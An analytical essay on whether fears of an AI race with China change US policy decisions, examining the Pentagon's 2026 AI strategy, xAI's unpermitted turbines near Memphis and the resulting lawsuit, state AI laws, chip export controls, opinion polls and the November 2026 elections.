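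On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent his commanders an AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. In it, he wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins," and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment."

Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. His list of "blockers" to eliminate includes testing, certification and security approvals, along with slow contracting and hiring. Software normally needs an authorization to operate before it can run on a military network, and he wanted offices to accept each other's authorizations quickly. According to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, a new Barrier Removal Board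 meets every month and can waive any requirement not in a statute. Contracts for AI must also permit "any lawful use," so developers cannot forbid a lawful use.

Requirements that Congress has set in law still apply, including realistic testing before a major weapon goes into full production. But a chatbot or planning tool may not count as a major weapon, and the department writes many of the rules for approving software. Hegseth did not say which tests the board should keep. He asked for monthly reports on how fast the main projects put AI into use, but the public text includes no request for the AI's failure rates.

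Defenders point out that America's adversaries are also adopting AI, so delay could weaken its ability to deter them, according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. The Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, as saying that xAI's model Grok had helped American forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury. An army that needed weeks to choose those targets might lose a war it could have won by moving faster.

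The race argument is most persuasive for military AI, because armies clearly compete. But Stanley's figure of about one target every three minutes does not show how many of the targets were correct, and at that pace a software fault could affect many strikes before anyone noticed.

The 30-day deadline is harder to defend. Suppose China's armed forces must wait 93 days for an equally good model but can use it the day they get it. Raschka measured that lag for the best open-weight model. The Pentagon could then add two months of testing to its 30 days and still be first. But this compares only general-purpose models, and an opponent with a weaker model could still gain an advantage by using it better.

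Hegseth can lawfully waive his own department's rules, and the public had little say in most of them. The people who lose influence are mostly inside the Pentagon. For example, a board whose purpose is to remove barriers can now overrule a tester who wants to delay a system.

### How environmental review and air permits work

The main environmental rules for data centres are decades older than today's AI. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a federal agency must consider a project's environmental effects before funding it, permitting it or providing land for it. If the effects may be significant, the agency writes a full impact statement, which can take years. For a smaller project, a shorter assessment may be enough. Types of project that normally have no significant effect get a "categorical exclusion" and need neither. A private data centre on private land may need no federal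 decision, in which case NEPA does not apply.

A project may need an air permit even if it uses no federal money or land. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national air standards, and each state carries them out through a plan that the EPA approves. Anyone who wants to build a major stationary source of pollution, such as a large power plant, needs a permit first. The public can comment on the draft permit, and the owner must install the best available pollution controls. If regulators do not act against a violation, citizens can sue the polluter.

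### The order of July 2025

On July 23, 2025, the same day as the Action Plan, President Trump signed an order called *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). He said he wanted to "vault the United States further into the lead" in critical technologies. AI data centres qualify for faster permitting if they need more than 100 megawatts of new power. The gas turbines, power lines and chip factories that serve them can qualify too.

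| Subject | Usual process | Order of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental review | Agencies study a project's effects unless an exclusion applies | Agencies create new exclusions for qualifying projects |
| Federal loans and grants | An agency with substantial control over the project reviews it | Agencies presume they lack that control if they pay less than half the cost |
| Air and water pollution | Developers follow the EPA's existing rules | The EPA writes or changes rules to speed up permits |
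| Endangered species, on chosen federal sites | Agencies usually consult wildlife officials about each project | One consultation covers ten years of common construction work |
| Wetlands and waterways | Developers need an individual permit or an existing nationwide one | The Army considers a nationwide permit for these projects |

Under the funding rule, a $1 billion data centre could receive $400 million in federal loans without the loans triggering a review. At $500 million, the presumption would no longer apply, although the project's effects on its neighbours would be the same.

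An executive order cannot repeal the Clean Air Act, and the EPA can usually change its rules only through notice and comment. This part of the order therefore started a regulatory process, while the presumption about loans took effect without one.

In December 2025 an EPA official told staff that enforcement "must properly consider Executive Orders," which by then included Trump's policy of global AI dominance. But early in 2026 the EPA ruled that gas turbines like those xAI was using in Mississippi need permits before they can run, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*. Earthjustice is an environmental law group that represents xAI's opponents in court. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that the Justice Department instead describes the EPA's position as a rejection of those opponents' legal theory.

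### xAI's turbines near Memphis

xAI, which SpaceX acquired in early 2026, trains Grok at Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The electricity grid couldn't supply enough power as soon as the company wanted, according to Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. xAI therefore installed gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. Its earlier data centre in south Memphis, Colossus 1, had also caused a dispute over turbines, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing* mentions.

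In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the Southaven turbines needed no air permits. It considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). In February 2026, after the EPA's ruling, thermal drone images showed turbines running without permits (Simon, 2026, *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*).

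xAI had 18 turbines in the summer of 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026), a blog post that cites press reports and court filings. *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit* reports that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, counted at least 27 when it sued in April 2026 and 57 by mid-May. In July, regulators' emails showed 59 turbines without permits, twice as many as the company had admitted (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*).

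Gaffney gives a still higher count of 69 temporary turbines for July. By then the plant could generate about 1,775 megawatts, enough for more than 1.4 million homes. It rivalled the largest power stations in the state, so it was harder to classify as portable equipment than a single turbine on a trailer, which might reasonably count as such.

The 27 turbines in the original complaint could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which cause smog, and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer, each year. These figures are maximum potential emissions, not measurements. Earthjustice says the plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. A permit would normally have set emission limits and required monitoring.

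Mississippi issued permits for permanent turbines in March 2026, so xAI had a lawful way to generate its own power. In July the company said it would need a year to remove all the turbines without permits (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*). If it keeps to that schedule, Southaven will have had "temporary" turbines for about two years.

### The government's attempt to end the lawsuit

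The NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech on April 14, 2026 (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). The NAACP is asking the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

On June 15 the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. It wrote that the NAACP "threatens American national, economic, and energy security" by trying to cut off Grok's power. It cited the president's policy of AI dominance and Stanley's account of how the military uses Grok. *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reports that the EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, joined the request in July.

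The Department of Justice argued that the government can end any citizen suit of this kind to which it objects, and that a court may not review its reasons. If that were the law, officials could in effect exempt a polluter from needing a permit by objecting to the lawsuit, without public comment or a change to the rules.

The government also appealed over its request to join the case. In a brief supporting that appeal, xAI wrote on October 12 that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict." A week later Judge Debra Brown let the government join but rejected its claim that it could end the suit (The Dispute Index, 2026, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*). On October 23 the government asked her to declare that the suit could not proceed over its objection (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines*).

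On October 30, Brown denied xAI's request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the state's assurance to xAI does not bind the court. She had not yet decided whether xAI broke the law or owes penalties. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that Elon Musk announced two more data centres at Southaven around the same time.

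In this case, one exemption helped justify another. Annett and Giordano, writing for the National Defense University, note that Hegseth announced his AI initiative at SpaceX and that the Pentagon planned to put Grok on its classified and unclassified networks. Once the military depended on Grok, the government could present an air pollution case as a threat to military operations.

### Money, investment and older reforms

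xAI had a strong commercial reason not to wait for permits. The energy-data firm Cleanview, which Gaffney cites, estimates that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, the 495 megawatts from the first 27 turbines could support about $5 billion to $6 billion in annual revenue. The maximum penalty for one violation that lasted a year would be about $45 million, less than 1 percent of that. Even if the court counted each turbine as a separate violation, the total would be about $1.2 billion. A company could find the risk worthwhile even if China had no AI industry.

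Mississippi's regulator relied on the definitions of "mobile" and "temporary", not on competition with China. Governor Tate Reeves, who supported dismissing the lawsuit according to the Mississippi Free Press, warned that a shutdown would cause "immediate and substantial disruption to the State's economy." *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center* (Daly and Condon, 2026) reports that the data centre project is worth $20 billion. Like CalChamber's objection to SB 1047, Reeves's warning was about one state's economy, not the country's lead in AI.

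Some of the July 2025 order continues ordinary permitting reform. Trump used a fast-track procedure that Congress created in 2015 for large infrastructure projects, and in 2023 Congress let federal agencies adopt each other's categorical exclusions. Joe Biden issued an order on AI infrastructure a week before he left office, and Trump's order revoked it. Complaints about slow permits were common well before anyone worried about an AI race, although the race gave Trump a reason to put data centres first.

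The race argument most clearly influenced the federal intervention. Without the policy of AI dominance and the military's use of Grok, the Justice Department would have had much less reason to defend turbines that a state had already excused. Its best argument is that waiting for a permit could take longer than the American lead lasts, since the Clean Air Act gives regulators up to a year to decide on a complete application. But a delay to xAI would not delay its American competitors, and Stanley himself described Grok as one of four proprietary models that can support national security work. Losing Grok might be a serious problem for the military units that use it, but it would not by itself end the American lead.

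### Voters respond

People who cannot comment on a federal permit can sometimes vote on whether a data centre may be built nearby. Harress reports that voters across the United States overwhelmingly rejected data centre projects and initiatives in the elections of November 3, 2026. In Southaven, Gaffney met a family living near such a project whose children say the noise of the turbines keeps them awake at night.

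A federal exclusion from environmental review does not override local control of land use, so these votes can stop projects that the federal government wants to speed up. They also leave less room for compromise than permits do, because a regulator can approve a power plant on condition that it installs better pollution controls, while a ballot measure usually offers only yes or no. No evidence shows that voters were reacting to skipped reviews, and many might have opposed the projects even after a full review. But a developer that saves a year by skipping a review in which neighbours could object may later lose the site in a local vote.

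## Whether the race argument changes decisions or only justifies them

Mississippi's regulator excused xAI's turbines without mentioning China, and the Justice Department later defended them by citing AI dominance. An official who cites the race may fear losing it, or may have decided on other grounds and picked the reason that sounds best. The race argument caused a decision only if officials would have decided differently without it.

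Several other explanations fit many of the same facts. Some officials dislike regulating any industry. Others depend on donors who want fewer rules, or listen to people who have personal access to them. Some have found real faults in a rule and would accept a better one. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and the race argument can still play a part. For example, a friend with access to the president may try to persuade him by saying that China is catching up.

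### Four tests

Timing is the easiest thing to check. If an official changes course soon after hearing the race argument, and nothing else has changed, the argument is a likely cause. David Sacks's defence of revoking Biden's AI order fails this test, because he cited a Chinese model released the same day as the revocation.

Changes to a rule's text can help show why people wanted them. Someone who fears losing time would probably cut only the parts that cause delay. Someone who dislikes regulation would probably want to remove the whole rule, and someone who doubts its quality would probably want to repair it. Private records also help, since people have less reason to disguise their motives when they write to colleagues. If a similar decision came out the same way without anyone mentioning China, the race argument was probably not needed.

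The cancelled signing of May 2026 meets these tests best. President Trump called it off within hours of a phone call from Sacks and gave the American lead as his reason. The order he later signed differed mainly in allowing 30 days for the review instead of 90.

Neither dislike of regulation nor money explains much. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote a source who said Trump thought the order was "just something doomers wanted," but Trump then signed nearly the same order, and ten days later his commerce secretary forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models. Transformer lists million-dollar gifts to Trump's inauguration fund from Meta and Nvidia, but also from Sam Altman, whose company favoured the review.

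It is harder to rule out that Sacks's access to the president, rather than the race argument, explains the change, because he had both. However, his other objection, about compulsory licences, had no visible effect on the text, and a president worried about time would change the number of days. The evidence that the argument had influence is therefore strong, but the effect was modest because companies could decline the review anyway.

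The most useful comparison is between SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and SB 53, which he signed a year later. Between the two decisions, DeepSeek released R1 and Washington became more anxious about China. If fear of China had decided the veto, Newsom should have been less willing to sign SB 53. SB 53 was designed differently, which supports his claim that he objected to SB 1047's design. It also imposed much lighter requirements, so he may also have wanted to keep AI companies in California.

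Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws is mixed evidence on whether the race argument changes decisions. He said American companies could not win the race under cumbersome rules, but he told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on most data centre matters. Local rules on data centres can delay a frontier developer more than almost any other state law, so he probably would not have made this exception if winning the race had determined which laws to exempt.

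Private records are mostly missing. Defence Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy comes closest to one, because he was instructing his own commanders, but he knew the public would read it too.

| Case | Evidence of influence | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled signing and shorter review, 2026 | Strong | Timing, Trump's stated reason and the change from 90 to 30 days | Sacks's access to Trump |
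| Pentagon AI strategy, 2026 | Fairly strong | Hegseth made speed the aim and set deadlines to match | Complaints about slow military purchasing are old |
| Federal support for xAI in court, 2026 | Moderate | The Justice Department cited AI dominance and the military's use of Grok | Elon Musk's access to Trump |
| Faster data centre permits, 2025 | Moderate | Trump put data centres first | Permitting reform had already begun |
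| Order against state AI laws, 2025 | Moderate | Trump's stated reason | The exception for data centres; the cost of differing laws |
| EU postponement, 2026 | Weak | Politicians cited competitiveness | Standards were late, and duties on frontier models stayed |
| Colorado's narrower law, 2026 | Weak | A federal lawsuit probably hurried legislators | State officials already wanted a narrower law |
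| Veto of SB 1047, 2024 | Very weak | Opponents of the bill made the argument | Newsom did not, and he signed SB 53 a year later |
| Mississippi's permit exemption, 2025 | None | Nothing | The regulator relied on the words "mobile" and "temporary" |

### Where the argument failed

The evidence that the race argument changes decisions is strongest where one person could decide. Congress heard the same argument for the moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1, and California and New York later regulated frontier developers.

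Opponents of the moratorium had something definite to lose, such as broadband money or a child safety law that their state was already enforcing. A lead over China is more remote. The race argument may therefore work best when the people who would lose from a decision have no part in making it. But Trump and Hegseth may simply have believed the argument from the start, while the 535 members of Congress held different views. There are too few cases to tell these explanations apart.

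### How the same fear produced export controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. A developer needs thousands of such chips to train a frontier model, and American companies design most of them. The United States could slow every Chinese developer at once by withholding the chips. The controls also heavily regulated American companies such as Nvidia, which lost customers.

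Fear of losing the race is easier to identify as a cause here than in most of the cases above. The national security commission on AI had recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021. Transformer, citing *WIRED*, attributes much of the work on the controls to a small group of officials and researchers, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China."

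The rival explanations are also weak. Dislike of regulation cannot explain a new regulation, and chip companies had no reason to support it. But the US government had an older motive, since it had restricted sales of military technology to China long before talk of an AI race.

Trump's advisers drew different conclusions from the same fear of China. Sacks argued that Chinese AI systems should run on American chips, because otherwise China would learn to build its own chips. An industry group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also resisted stronger controls, but Anthropic, which fears China at least as much, wants them.

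The two sides disagree mainly about what counts as winning. If AGI is a few years away and would give its owner lasting dominance, keeping chips from China in the meantime could decide the race. If winning means worldwide use of American technology, every chip sold in China helps a little. A person who only wants America to win cannot choose between these policies without also deciding what winning means and how soon it could happen.

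The race argument can support both a rule and its repeal, so it cannot explain either one without some further belief or interest. It can still help policymakers choose between rules, because it favours those that slow the rival more than the leader. Suppose chip controls slow Chinese developers by 10 percent and American developers by 2 percent, the latter because American chipmakers have less money to invest. Over a year, China loses 1.2 months of progress and America about a quarter of a month, so the American lead grows by about one month. A compulsory safety test for American models alone would shrink that lead, so someone who wants the test has to defend it by the harm it prevents.

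### What voters would give up for safety

Polls give little support for another possible explanation, that politicians cite China because voters like to hear it. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026 (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Sixty-four percent said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, and 8 percent said too slowly. Even among Republicans, 54 percent said too quickly.

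The same people rated the importance of several goals for the government. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control "extremely" or "very" important, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. People could rate every goal highly, so the ratings show which goals they care about most without making them give anything up.

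Other pollsters have asked about the trade-off directly. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether to require independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development." Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach that would manage risks and rapid progress that would keep America ahead of countries like China. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a survey by his polling company, Change Research, that mentioned the possible loss of the lead to China. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarises a Politico poll about slowing down to reduce the risk that AI could destroy humanity.

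| Poll | Source | Respondents | Possible cost of safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults | Slower AI development | 86 percent for safety standards, 9 percent against |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Balara | Registered voters | Less rapid progress against countries like China | 8 in 10 for care, 2 in 10 for speed |
| Change Research, April 3–7, 2026 | Swartz | 2,702 registered voters | Losing the lead to China | A majority for stricter rules |
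| Politico, September 2026 | Goddard | Americans | Falling behind other countries | Split |

Support for caution seems to weaken as its downside is made more explicit, as one would expect if the race argument persuades some people. But the pollsters asked about different things, and it is easier to support a safety standard that might slow development than to support slowing down itself. Fox's careful option also sounded more sensible than the alternative, and Swartz reports a majority without giving its size.

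In an earlier Change Research survey of 2,299 registered voters in March 2025, majorities supported keeping the American lead and also supported stricter rules at home, even if those rules made American companies less competitive. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, 43 percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in AI, including 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats. The share was more than twice as high among people over 64 as among those under 30.

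Few voters agree with Trump's claim that America is ahead in AI. In Pew's survey, 36 percent of respondents thought China was more advanced, 12 percent thought the United States was, and a third were not sure. The belief that China is ahead has evidently not made most Americans want fewer rules.

People can also find an argument against a rule convincing and still support the rule. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) reports a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults, conducted between July 30 and August 7, 2025. The researchers described a proposal for compulsory tests of AI used in important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job, and presented five arguments on each side. Sixty percent of respondents found it convincing that so much caution would hurt innovation, but 79 percent, including 84 percent of Republicans, then favoured the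 tests. None of the five opposing arguments mentioned China, and the proposal was not about frontier models, so the survey can't show how respondents would have reacted to the race argument.

A simple experiment could measure the race argument's effect. Researchers would ask everyone the same question about a safety rule, after telling a random half that China was close behind. With 1,000 people in each half, a difference of more than about four percentage points between the two halves' answers would be unlikely to arise by chance. A search of the published research found no experiment of this kind.

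The closest experiments test something other than the race argument. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) cites one by Heinrich and Witko, in which presenting AI as a threat to jobs raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology, so framing can matter. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) varied the features of proposed rules in seven countries. Before that experiment, respondents said whether they thought AI needs regulation at all, and agreement was highest in China, Britain and the United States. China is the feared rival in the race argument, and its public apparently wants rules too, though Chinese respondents may not feel free to criticise regulation.

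### The elections of November 2026

Republicans were divided over AI before the elections. Steve Bannon and other conservatives asked for compulsory AI testing, which Frazier and Rozenshtein saw as a sign of the Trump movement's deep suspicion of Silicon Valley. These conservatives see large technology companies as a domestic threat, and the argument that those companies must beat China does not change their view.

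Democrats won both chambers in November, gaining at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*), but the result should not be read as a verdict on the race argument. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) favours strong AI legislation but concedes that AI does not seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local contests. A *New York Times*/Siena poll in September even gave Republicans a small advantage on handling AI (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). In the AP-NORC survey two weeks later, 39 percent trusted neither party on the subject.

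Groups on both sides that spent money to influence AI policy had poor results. Stan reports that in South Carolina, where Leading the Future supported the Republican Darline Graham, her opponent called her "Data Center Darline." *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists losses in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas for candidates supported by Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group. In a Kansas advertisement, the group warned that left-wing politicians would regulate AI "for their benefit."

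Hashim writes that groups favouring safety rules "won big," but White's results are more mixed. Public First spent $600,000 against a Colorado Republican who lost his seat, but it also spent $960,000 in a primary to help an Alabama Republican who then lost the general election. Most Republicans in close races lost that night, whoever paid for their advertisements, so these results are weak evidence of which AI message voters preferred. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

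### Prospects in the new Congress

The outgoing Congress did very little about AI. In late September the only measure it seemed likely to pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Democrats plan to do much more from January. *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Claims Journal, describes bills that would protect households from the cost of powering data centres, require independent tests of advanced AI and clarify when developers are liable for harm. Representative Lori Trahan will promote the bills on testing and liability.

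Trump can veto any of these bills, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him. On the morning after the elections, Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with as many as 56 senators and 261 representatives. Even then, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto, but only four Republican senators to end debate in the Senate.

Hashim nonetheless expects a law within months. He thinks it will be stricter than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Trahan and Obernolte, and will require tests and approval for the most powerful models. In his view, Trump hates losing and may turn against the advisers who led him to defeat, while AI companies will soften their opposition to please the new majority. His forecast depends heavily on guesses about Trump. Londono expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards lighter rules instead. Londono's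 prediction seems more likely unless something goes badly wrong, since Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules.

As committee chairs, Democrats don't need the president's signature to compel executives to testify, and Representative Greg Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath. In October, Democrats on House committees asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI had acted in unintended ways. Hearings could also produce some of the missing private records of what companies tell officials about China.

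Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks a crisis could create enough support to overcome the president's opposition. He also suggests Democrats could add AI rules to bills that Congress must pass every year. A safety rule passed this way would have the same procedural fault as the ban on state AI laws that Republicans tried to attach to such bills in 2025.
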